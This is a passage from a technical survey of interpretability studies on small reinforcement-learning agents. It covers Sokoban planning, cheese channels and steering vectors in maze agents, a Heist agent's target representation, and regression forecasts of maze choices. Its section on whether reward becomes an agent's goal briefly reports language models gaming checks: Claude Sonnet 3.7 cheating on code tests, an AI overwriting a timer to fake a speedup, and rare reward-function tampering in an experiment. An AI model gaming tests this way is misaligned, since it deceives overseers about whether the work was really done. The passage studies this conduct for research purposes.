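The network's weights also show that it builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights encode where a push in each direction takes a box, so they contain part of a transition model. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two directions are active for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The researchers found similar structures in four other agents they trained from different random starts.

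Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q-function, because the activations spread positive and negative information along a path and determine which alternative the agent chooses. If that is right, the agent has two valuations. The value head estimates the return, and the path activations determine where the boxes go.

The value head's predictions and the agent's behavior can conflict. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the path activations do not seem to take length into account. The agent usually chooses short paths only because they connect a box to its target sooner. One test used a level with a 13-step path and a 7-step path to the same target. The network started with both paths already planned except for the last two squares. It completed both and chose the longer one, although the six extra steps reduced its score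 by 0.6 points. When the longer path had three squares left to plan and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

The researchers suspect that the value head counts the active squares in the path channels and gives a lower value when there are more of them. If so, the agent took the longer path even though the value head gave that path a lower value. The researchers did not report the value head's output in this test, which would have shown whether its ranking of the paths differed from the agent's choice.

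Knowing the mechanism also helped explain failures on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training (including the outer walls). The agent could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, but in larger ones the path activations faded before the plan was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, though larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The original output heads, including the value head, accept only the training size, so the researchers used a separate probe to choose actions on these boards and could not have used the value head to predict the failures.

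Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make it switch plans for no apparent reason. Researchers can read the chosen plan from the path channels, but they cannot always predict which plan the agent will choose.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

Training penalised the Sokoban agent for every step, but the agent did not learn to compare path lengths. TurnTrout had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that there is no general reason to expect an agent to pursue the reward it was trained on. In methods such as PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and those computations need not represent reward.

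The essay gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts away rubbish. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it does not automatically become inclined to press the button. TurnTrout reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

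According to the essay, selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object, for example, agents that seek red objects do equally well. CoinRun is such a case because every rewarded episode in training also ended at the far right. Reward is therefore not necessarily the actor's goal, even though the critic learns to predict it.

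The strongest reply is about which algorithms the argument covers. A 2024 forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The essay itself covers only methods such as PPO, which learn a policy without a model of the environment. It contrasts them with value iteration, which spreads the value of rewarding states to their neighbours until the estimates settle. The agent then moves to whichever state has the highest value, so with enough updates it will travel to a large reward however far away it is. TurnTrout suggests that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation at run time is search.

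Another reply is that reward and the intended task rarely match perfectly. If an agent could often get slightly more reward by working out what its trainer will reward, training would favour agents that do so. This objection is serious for systems that learn from human ratings, but it is not decisive, because other features of training, such as a bias towards simpler solutions, can outweigh a small difference in reward.

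Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, accepts that agents do not pursue reward by definition but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. Järviniemi gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that cheated on the tests meant to check its code. In a December 2025 update, TurnTrout classified such cases as specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy a task. As evidence against reward optimization, TurnTrout cited an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A reader responded with a harder case, in which an AI told to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it returned zero.

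In the update, TurnTrout also withdraws one of the original arguments, which relied on an agent forming other goals before it learned about reward. Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen any reasoning about it that they already do. TurnTrout therefore considers reward optimization more likely than the essay suggested, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

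The CoinRun agent earned high rewards in training and then ran past the coin, which supports the essay's narrower claim. It provides little evidence about language models, because nothing suggests that a small network trained only on game images has a concept of reward that training could strengthen.

### When a value reading is evidence about behaviour

How much a value reading reveals about behaviour depends on what selects the agent's actions.

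| Agent | What selects the action | How useful a value reading is |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent | The highest action value | Predicts the action, even when the estimate is wrong |
| AlphaZero-style agent | A search that uses both heads | Useful if it covers the later positions that the search reaches |
| PPO agent | The policy head | Indirect evidence, strongest in states like those in training |
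| Sokoban DRC agent | A plan in the hidden layers, read by the policy head | Less direct than reading the path channels |

A researcher can measure how often a PPO agent's actor and critic agree in familiar states, but the passable wall shows that this figure may not hold in novel ones. Even a perfect prediction of the critic's output in a novel state would leave the agent's next action uncertain. To predict that action, it is better to examine the signals that feed the actor, such as the channels that mark a maze agent's target.

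## How maze agents represent their target, and how they can be redirected

Mini and colleagues studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, and found channels that mark the position of the cheese. Editing these channels often sent the agent to a different part of the maze, so the channels influence the actor. A later study of a Heist agent, which has to reach several objects in a fixed order, found a quite different arrangement.

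### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents. They trained agent n with the cheese on a random free square within the top right n-by-n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied agent 5. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The agent has no memory, but it receives an image of the whole maze at every step. It always starts in the bottom left corner, and because the mazes have no loops, only one direct path leads from there to any other square.

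In test mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner and sometimes to neither. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the test mazes that had a decision square, and the researchers could partly predict its choice from a few distances in the maze.

In training, agent 5's cheese could be on any free square of the 5-by-5 region, so the agent could not earn the full reward just by heading for the corner. It needed some way to locate the cheese, at least within that region. Agent 1 did not, because its cheese was always in the same square. Turner, one of the researchers, found that agent 1 never goes out of its way for cheese.

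### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how each of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network changed. In 11 of them, a spot of positive activation moved with the cheese. The best studied is channel 55, whose activations are normally around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere.

Convolutional layers make this kind of channel likely because they apply the same filters at every position. A filter that learned to detect cheese in the top right corner will also respond to cheese in the bottom left. A forecaster can therefore expect the detector to keep working in places where no cheese appeared during training. When the agent walks past cheese outside the corner, these channels probably detected it, but the later layers gave the signal too little weight.

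The channels give the position only roughly. The maze can be up to 25 squares wide, but each channel has 16 activations across, so one activation covers about one and a half squares.

The researchers picked out the 11 channels by eye, and a channel that tracks the cheese might not affect what the agent does. As a first check, Mini and colleagues set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This reliably made the agent a little less inclined to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect.

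### Swapping activations between mazes

A more thorough test replaced the activations of all 11 channels with activations from another maze.

1. Run the network on maze A, with the agent at the decision square, and note the most probable action.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and record the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but overwrite the 11 channels with the recording from maze B before the later layers do their work.

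If the channels encode only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with ones recorded in another maze should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese in that maze is in a different place. The agent should then act as if its own cheese had moved.

Mini and colleagues ran this test on 200 mazes. Recordings with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence decisions mainly through the position of the cheese. The 11% means the channels also carry something else, perhaps information about nearby walls.

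A figure well below 100% is expected for swaps with a different cheese position, because the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway. The agent tended to go to the cheese position from the recorded maze when that position was near the top right corner. If it was in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right corner instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner.

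Another measurement gave weaker results. The researchers calculated how much a swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, and repeated the test with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese channels respond to a change in cheese position and the other channels do not. But if the cheese channels carried only the position, their figure for cheese in the same place should be close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for the random channels. The researchers had expected a clearer result, and suspect that they picked channels with a large effect on the agent's actions in general. A large change at one junction also hardly affects the average, because most squares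 are in corridors where the agent has no real choice.

### Redirecting the agent with one activation

If the later layers treat a positive spot in channel 55 as cheese, creating such a spot should attract the agent. Mini and colleagues changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the artificial spot, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

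To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every square of a maze in turn. For each target they calculated a normalized path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the direct path:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps, and pᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at step i. Taking the nth root makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, raised the average to 0.695.

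These figures are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the agent walks straight to the target only 1.3% of the time, though it may still get there after some wrong turns. At 0.695 per step, it does so 2.6% of the time, so a seemingly small improvement doubles the chance of a direct walk. Very different failures can also produce similar scores. A path with nine steps at 95% and one crucial turn at 2% also scores about 0.65, even though the agent nearly always goes the wrong way at that turn.

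The average probability was about 0.9 for target squares on the path from the start to the top right corner, but it fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from that path. The edits still raised the probability at every distance, compared with the unedited network. For the largest mazes, Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about 11 activations would redirect the agent to the top left corner 50% of the time and to the bottom right corner 14% of the time.

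Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right corner. The negative activations in channel 55 seem to matter little. When the researchers set the channel to −0.2 everywhere except at the target, the agent was about as easy to redirect and only slightly less attracted to the real cheese.

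Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other circuits for finding cheese besides the 11 channels. This is plausible, and the CoinRun agent also had ways of detecting buzzsaws that its buzzsaw feature did not capture. But the edits are crude, which could explain part of the gap. Real cheese produces a natural pattern across all 128 channels. The edit to channel 55 produces a single spot about nine times as strong as usual and leaves the other channels indicating that no cheese is there.

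### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers also changed the agent's behaviour with steering vectors. Each vector is the difference between the same layer's activations in two versions of a maze, with the agent at the starting square in both:

cheese vector = a(maze with cheese) − a(same maze without cheese)

top-right vector = a(maze with an added path to the top right) − a(original maze)

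Here a stands for the layer's activations. The added path opens up a square closer to the extreme top right of the image than any the agent could reach before. (The main text of the paper prints the second subtraction the other way round and removes the cheese from one of the mazes. The paper's appendix and Turner's own account describe the version given here.) At every later step, the researchers add the vector to the current activations, multiplied by a coefficient α:

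a′ = a + α × vector

A negative α subtracts the vector. For example, a hypothetical layer could have two activations, the first responding to cheese and the second to an open path in the top right.

| Situation | Activations |
|---|---|
| Original maze, agent at the start | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Cheese removed, agent at the start | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Path added, agent at the start | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Original maze, agent further on | (0.5, 0.2) |

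The cheese vector is (0.6, 0.1) − (−0.2, 0.1) = (0.8, 0), and the top-right vector is (0.6, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.1) = (0, 0.4). When the agent has moved further through the maze, subtracting the cheese vector gives (−0.3, 0.2), adding the top-right vector gives (0.5, 0.6), and doing both gives (−0.3, 0.6).

Subtracting the cheese vector is guaranteed to work at the starting square, because it produces exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. It may not work elsewhere, because the activations change as the agent moves, and the fixed vector no longer matches the difference the cheese makes to them.

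In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of the action towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's behaviour incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. In several mazes the agent acted almost exactly as if the researchers had hidden the cheese, though in at least one it did not.

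Adding the top-right vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Turner had given the first attempt only a 30% chance of working. In one maze, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and a coefficient of 1 had a strong one. Raising it to 5 changed little more, but at 20 the agent's actions no longer made sense. In small mazes, the vector often had no effect.

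A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another, but not always as intended. For example, a vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the top-right corner.

### Why the opposite edits fail

Mini and colleagues found that adding the cheese vector had almost no effect on the action probabilities. It should have increased cheese-seeking if the vector controlled how strongly the agent seeks cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector also did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

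The researchers reasonably suggest that subtracting the cheese vector removes the signal that cheese is present at a certain place, while adding it strengthens a signal that is already there, which may make no difference to the later layers. This fits Mini and colleagues' finding that a cheese vector from one maze works in another if the cheese is in the same place or within about two squares of it, and usually fails otherwise. If the vector represented a general level of attraction to cheese, its effect should not depend on position in this way.

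The same reasoning explains why the +5.5 edit works. The edit adds a signal where there was none, which gives the later layers new information, whereas adding the cheese vector mostly repeats information they already receive.

Turner could not explain why the attempt to repel the agent from the corner failed. The relevant activations may already be at or below zero in the original maze. The next block of layers begins by replacing negative numbers with zero, so lowering these activations further would have little effect there. However, a second route carries negative values forward, and the published results do not test this explanation.

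Adding either vector did not have the opposite effect of subtracting it. An edit's effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence about its effect in the other.

### Whether the channels hold a goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader of their post asked why it was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese has to change the agent's picture of the maze but not its goal.

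The researchers gave two replies. First, channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, so the channels are not interchangeable records of one fact. Second, they used "motivation" as shorthand for any part of the network that attracts the agent to a location that moves with the cheese. By that definition, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is located also changes its motivation. They added that any motivation must be built from simple operations, each of which will look like mere bookkeeping when examined alone.

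The reader accepted that motivations consist of simpler parts but thought the distinction still mattered in practice. A false belief about the cheese reliably redirects a simple maze agent, but nobody could be sure what a given false belief would make a more capable agent with complicated plans do. The reader wanted to reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that allow reliable control. The researchers agreed that editing beliefs would not give such control over advanced systems, but said their main aim was to understand how motivations are built.

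Much of this disagreement is about words, but there is an empirical question about whether the 11 channels represent only where the cheese is or also how strongly it attracts the agent. Most of the evidence favours position alone. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, while adding it does almost nothing. The subtraction works only when the cheese is in roughly the same place as it was when the vector was computed. The agent also still heads for the corner when signals for distant cheese are swapped in, so the signal alone does not make the agent go to the position it represents.

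The researchers set channel 55 to +5.5 because this worked better than its usual 0.6, which is some evidence that a stronger signal can attract the agent more. But the other ten channels still indicated that there was no cheese at the target, so the edit may have needed the extra strength to outweigh them.

The top-right vector is harder to classify. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner, which would make it more like a goal. But it comes from a maze with an extra path, so it may instead make the network respond as if such a path existed. The vector transfers to mazes with different walls, which fits the first reading somewhat better.

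Another reader of the post proposed finding where the network begins to plan its moves by subtracting the cheese at different layers. Subtraction would erase the cheese from the input image, and it should also work at any layer that still processes what is in the image. The first layer where it fails would show that planning has begun by that point. Another test would be to train an agent in mazes where cheese is sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalised, with the colour of the walls indicating which. A channel's activations should differ between the two kinds of maze if it represents a goal, but not if it represents only position.

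If the channels represent only the cheese's position, how much the cheese adds to the critic's value estimate depends on the later layers. The value head takes its input from the same trunk as the policy head, so the +5.5 edit could also be used to study the value head. If the value head responds to the artificial spot as it does to cheese, its output should rise as the spot moves closer to the agent. The experiments measured only the agent's actions.

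### An agent with several targets

The maze agent has only one object to find, but when an agent has to choose among several, its network also needs to represent which one comes next. Bush and colleagues saw signs of this in a game with pills and ghosts, where their agent often seemed to plan a path to a particular pill, or to a ghost when ghosts were edible. Their probes, which predicted the squares the agent would cross, had relatively low scores. They suspect that the agent plans in terms of targets, which the squares reflect only indirectly.

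A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examined how an agent chooses its target in Heist, where it has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. The researcher used a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues, and trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels. Its average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

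To compare the objects fairly, the researcher built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through it once. At each step, the researcher ran the network on four versions of the image, which differed only in whether the object was the blue key, green key, red key or gem.

The same channels in the network were active for all four objects, but at different levels. If the network had worked like the maze agent's, some channels might have responded only to the blue key and others only to the gem. As the agent walked, each channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way whatever the object was. The average correlation between these curves was 0.956 in one convolutional layer (conv3a) and 0.931 in the next (conv4a).

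The meaning of such a channel depends on its level. A researcher who saw a channel activate whenever a blue key was in view might label it "blue key", and would then be surprised when it responded to the gem.

The thesis suggests that agents with several goals may represent them differently from agents with one. The two agents also differ in other ways, including network depth. Depth alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the CoinRun network also had five convolutional layers and mostly kept coins, buzzsaws and enemies in separate channels. The role of the objects may matter more. In CoinRun, the agent has to approach coins and avoid buzzsaws, while in Heist it eventually has to go to every object, so one set of channels can represent them all.

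### Changing the target with a single constant

If the level of activation indicates the target, raising or lowering it everywhere might change which object the agent goes to. The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm. The maze had no locks, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93% of runs, as its training had required.

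The researcher then added the same constant to every activation in a layer. The agent went to the green key first in 94% of runs with +4.8 added in conv4a, and to the red key first in 52% with −5.8. It could still navigate the maze, although it more often collected nothing at extreme settings.

The other layers responded differently. In conv2a, shifts of only 0.3 were enough, and +0.30 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. Steering the agent to the red key therefore required a negative constant in one layer and a positive one in another. The agent was easiest to steer to the gem through the first layer, conv1a, where the best constant worked in 50% of runs, compared with 12% in conv2a and 3% in conv4a. The researcher acknowledged that it was difficult to predict which constant would lead to which object.

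A pattern in the activations explains part of this. At the start of an episode, many channels are strongly negative in parts of the maze where the agent still has something to collect. When it collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. In one conv4a channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the episode, when the agent already has the blue key and the green key is next.

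By the same logic, a larger positive constant should lead the agent to the red key and then to the gem. But in conv4a, steering it to the red key required a negative constant, and the researcher had no firm explanation. The account correctly describes the switch from blue to green but could not have predicted the switch to red.

### Setting regions to zero

The researcher tested this pattern more directly by setting the activations in part of the maze to zero. If strongly negative activations mark places still worth visiting, the agent should then avoid that part. In the cross-shaped maze, the researcher zeroed the activations in three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. The walls had not changed, so it could still have walked anywhere.

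The effect did not depend on which object was in which arm. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of any chosen arm, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

This is the best causal evidence in the study, partly because zero is a normal value for these activations. A region set to zero resembles one where the agent has already collected everything, which the network often encountered in training. Most of the other successful edits were less natural. In one experiment, the researcher set a channel to a chosen value at a single location and recorded which object the agent went to. Most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of ordinary activations.

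The maze agent's +5.5 edit was also far outside the usual range. Swapping activations or setting regions to zero is therefore more informative for predicting behaviour in new states than placing a large value at one location. Even a shift of +4.8, which is modest for some channels, produces an unusual state when applied to every channel and position at once.

### Looking for cleaner features

A channel can respond to several objects because the network has mixed separate features. A sparse autoencoder can sometimes separate these features. It is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of features from a larger set, with only a few active at a time. The Cape Town researcher trained five autoencoders for each of two layers, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels.

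The agent performed almost as well with the rewritten activations, but the new features were no more specialised than the channels. A single feature could still redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the feature's activation level. The researcher concluded that the network does represent its target by activation level. The result supports this conclusion but does not prove it, since a different method might find more specialised features.

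The researcher also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent was going to next and the direction of its next move. In the table, "conv" layers are convolutional and "fc" layers are dense. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time for the object and 25% for the direction.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
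| Next object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction of movement | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researcher interpreted this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers turn it into a direction. The first stage is clear, but the second is less so, because the convolutional layer conv3a predicts the direction about as well as the dense layer fc1 does.

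The lowest scores are probably due to a problem with the probes. Some individual channels in conv1a identified the blue or red key with more than 90% accuracy, so a probe on the whole layer should have done better than guessing. The direction score for fc3 is also hard to reconcile with the agent's good navigation if that layer supplies the action probabilities.

The target was also easiest to find in the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to read a map of an 11-by-11 grid from the model's activations. An early layer already contained information about the target's position, but the map was most accurate in a middle layer and less accurate in a late one.

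### How well researchers could predict the effects

Researchers have had some success predicting whether an edit will carry over to a closely related agent. After the cheese vector worked on agent 5, Turner gave an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least 7 of the other 14 maze agents, which had the same architecture and nearly the same training. It worked on all of them except agent 1, which never seeks cheese, although the result for agent 2 was somewhat ambiguous.

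Predictions about new kinds of edit have been much less reliable. The failure to repel the maze agent from the corner surprised the researchers, and the constants that redirected the Heist agent came from trying a range of values. In more open-ended games, even finding a signal to edit can be hard. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a failed attempt to find and redirect goal-directed reasoning in a small agent. The researcher found only reflexes tied to particular goals, and could partly redirect them with edits.

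## Forecasting a maze agent's choices in mazes it never trained on

In training, agent 5 always found the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes takes it and sometimes heads for that corner. An observer can try to forecast which it will do from the maze alone, without editing or running the network.

### A forecast from three distances

Mini and colleagues tested how well simple measurements of a maze predict the agent's choice. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. For each of these, they predicted whether the agent reached the cheese. When it didn't, it usually went to the corner and rarely ended up anywhere else.

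The researchers started with 11 measurements, mostly straight-line and walking distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner. Six of them predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese", and the best reached 77.5% by itself. Many of these distances overlap heavily. For example, the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. The researchers therefore kept only the three measurements whose effects had the same sign in all 2,000 random divisions of the data:

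- c, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square;
- w, the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese;
- d, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

They combined these in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability:

L = 1.355 − 1.405c − 0.577w − 0.516d

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

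These coefficients make sense only if the distances are rescaled. If c were in squares, cheese ten squares from the corner would lower L by 14, and the agent would almost never reach it. The forecasts below assume that each distance is measured in standard deviations above or below its average, so they are only illustrative.

| Maze | c | w | d | L | Chance of reaching the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
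| All distances average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.36 | 79% |
| Cheese far from the corner | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Cheese far from the corner but near the decision square | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1.04 | 74% |
| Cheese far from both | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1.14 | 24% |

Using the three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is about 38% fewer errors. Some errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its actions from its action probabilities and ran only once in each maze. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so forecasts of a 49% and a 24% chance of reaching the cheese both count as "no cheese".

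In an earlier analysis with four distances, Mini and colleagues reached 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%, or about 46% fewer errors. The two analyses used different sets of mazes, so the fourth distance may not explain the difference in results.

The researchers fitted both regressions to 80% of the agent's runs in the new mazes and tested them on the other 20%. The results therefore show that someone who has watched the agent in thousands of mazes with displaced cheese can forecast what it will do in more mazes of the same kind. The same method would not have worked on runs from the training mazes, because the agent reached the cheese in nearly all of them and there were almost no failures to learn from.

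### Which distances matter

The cheese's distance from the corner is the most useful of the three predictors. Dropping it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two leaves accuracy close to 82%. In one maze, the agent detoured four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

Hand-edited mazes provide causal evidence that walking distance affects the agent's choice. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They looked at the agent's first move from the decision square. This matters because a longer path also gives the agent more chances to take a wrong turn, which alone could make it reach the cheese less often.

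The evidence for the straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this distance did not reduce accuracy. If the effect is real, it is surprising for an agent trained to maximise discounted reward, because the return depends on walking distance, not straight-line distance. Discounting also seems too weak to explain the effect of walking distance, since at γ = 0.999 ten extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only 1%.

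### A coefficient with the wrong sign

The fourth distance in the earlier analysis was from the decision square to the top right 5-by-5 region. Mini and colleagues expected the agent to take the cheese less often when this distance was large, since such mazes look less like the training mazes. Instead, the coefficient was +1.326, which associates larger distances with taking the cheese more often. The sign was negative, as expected, when they used this distance alone, but leaving it out of the full regression made the forecasts worse. They could not explain the result but suspected that their statistical model was too simple.

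Geometry may partly explain the positive coefficient on the distance between the decision square and the corner. A regression coefficient describes how the predicted outcome changes when one measurement changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose the cheese is 5 squares from the decision square and 10 from the corner. If the decision square is 15 squares from the corner, the cheese lies on the straight line between them, so going to the cheese also brings the agent closer to the corner. If the decision square is only 5 squares from the corner, the cheese lies in exactly the opposite direction. The positive sign could therefore mean that the agent prefers cheese in roughly the same direction as the corner. The researchers did not test this, but could have done so by adding the angle between the two directions to the regression.

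### The same pattern in other agents

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-distance regression for 13 of the maze agents, using about 550 mazes for each. The agents' training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. Walking distance and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative coefficients in all 13 agents. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine agents, zero in three and positive in one.

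Agent 5 was among them, and its individual coefficients are uncertain. In the smaller sample, the coefficient was −0.348 for walking distance and −0.745 for straight-line distance, compared with −0.577 and −0.516 before. The sum is −1.093 both times. As with the coin and the end wall, the two usually go together, so the data determine their combined effect much better than the share of each.

The comparison supports the general forecast that agents trained this way will take cheese more often when it is nearby and close to the corner. It does not show how accurately a regression fitted to one agent would predict another agent's choices.

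### Forecasts made before the results

The public forecasts on TurnTrout's prediction post are a better test of prediction in novel states, because readers knew how the agent had trained but most had not seen it in mazes with displaced cheese. (One had discussed the results with the team.)

For each distance, one reader gave a probability that the agent would be more likely to take the cheese if that distance were shorter and the others were the same.

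| Shorter distance | Reader's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Probably true |
| Decision square to cheese, walking | 73% | True |
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 90% | True |
| Cheese to top right square, walking | 92% | Opposite sign, but unreliable |
| Decision square to 5-by-5 region, straight line | 40% | Opposite sign in the earlier analysis |

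The first three forecasts have an average squared error of 0.06, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Counting the fourth forecast as wrong raises the average to 0.25, which would erase that advantage. But the fourth distance overlaps so much with the third that its sign in a joint regression means little, and when used alone it has the sign the reader expected. The reader did better than the researchers on the fifth forecast, giving only a 40% chance to an effect the researchers had expected.

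Other readers described the behaviour in words. One expected the agent to go to the top right unless it came near the cheese, perhaps within five squares, and thought that only straight-line distance would matter. The reader was right about the general pattern, but walking distance clearly matters too. Logistic regression always produces a smooth curve, so it cannot show whether there is a sharp limit at five squares.

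Another reader was 75% confident that the agent would reach cheese in the top left or bottom right of very large mazes less than 33% of the time. This was probably correct for the bottom right, where a later experiment found that the agent very rarely succeeded in 25-by-25 mazes. A similar forecast, that the agent would rarely get cheese outside its favoured part of the maze, looks too pessimistic for smaller mazes, because the agent reached cheese in the extreme bottom right corner of 15-by-15 mazes 40% of the time.

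Five readers gave probabilities of 60% to 85% that the team would find at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. The team reached this conclusion but later added that the agent's goals were richer than these two, since in some mazes the agent settles well below the top right region. Readers disagreed more about whether the agent would have a single objective. Four gave this a probability of 10% or less, and one gave it 80%. These answers are hard to score because the outcome depends on how the researchers interpret the behaviour.

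Before the project began, TurnTrout had also predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for walking distance. The regression supports this, though not firmly.

People who knew only how the agent had trained predicted fairly well which maze features would matter and in which direction. They did much less well at predicting exact limits, and none gave a probability for an individual maze, so their forecasts cannot be compared directly with the regression's 82.4%.

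### How far the influence of the cheese reaches

A later study examined why nearby cheese has more effect. The researcher removed all the inner walls from a 15-by-15 maze and compared the agent's action probabilities with and without cheese. Without cheese, the agent clearly preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or a corner, and its preferences in the middle looked arbitrary. Adding cheese in any of the other three corners or near the centre changed the agent's actions near the cheese but had little effect farther away.

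The researcher expected the later layers to lose information about distant cheese, and trained probes on each layer to check. The probes were perfectly accurate in most layers, wherever the agent stood, and about 90% accurate even at the policy head. In the layer with the 11 cheese channels, a probe could detect the cheese from a single activation. The agent therefore ignores distant cheese even though the network detects it.

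To see where in the network distance starts to matter, the researcher put cheese in the bottom left corner and moved the agent away from it along the diagonal, measuring at each square how much the cheese changed the activations in every layer. In the early layers, the change was about the same at any distance. In the later layers, it was much larger when the agent was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four diagonal squares away. The change peaked in the dense layer just before the two heads.

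The researcher concluded that this layer encodes how much the agent values being near the cheese, because the layer feeds the value head. But it also feeds the policy head, so a large change in the layer could just as well reflect a stronger preference for moving towards the cheese, with little effect on the value.

The exact change in value is easy to calculate by multiplying the change in this layer's activations by the value head's weights. The study measured only the overall size of the change in activations. Even a large change would barely affect the value if it were nearly perpendicular to the weights.

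The four-square limit may also be specific to these tests. Every training maze had inner walls, so an open maze is a novel state. The study used only one maze size, and most distance measurements came from a single diagonal. In ordinary mazes, the agent's choice also depends on how far the cheese is from the corner, and this experiment did not vary that distance separately.

### The same signal with a different meaning

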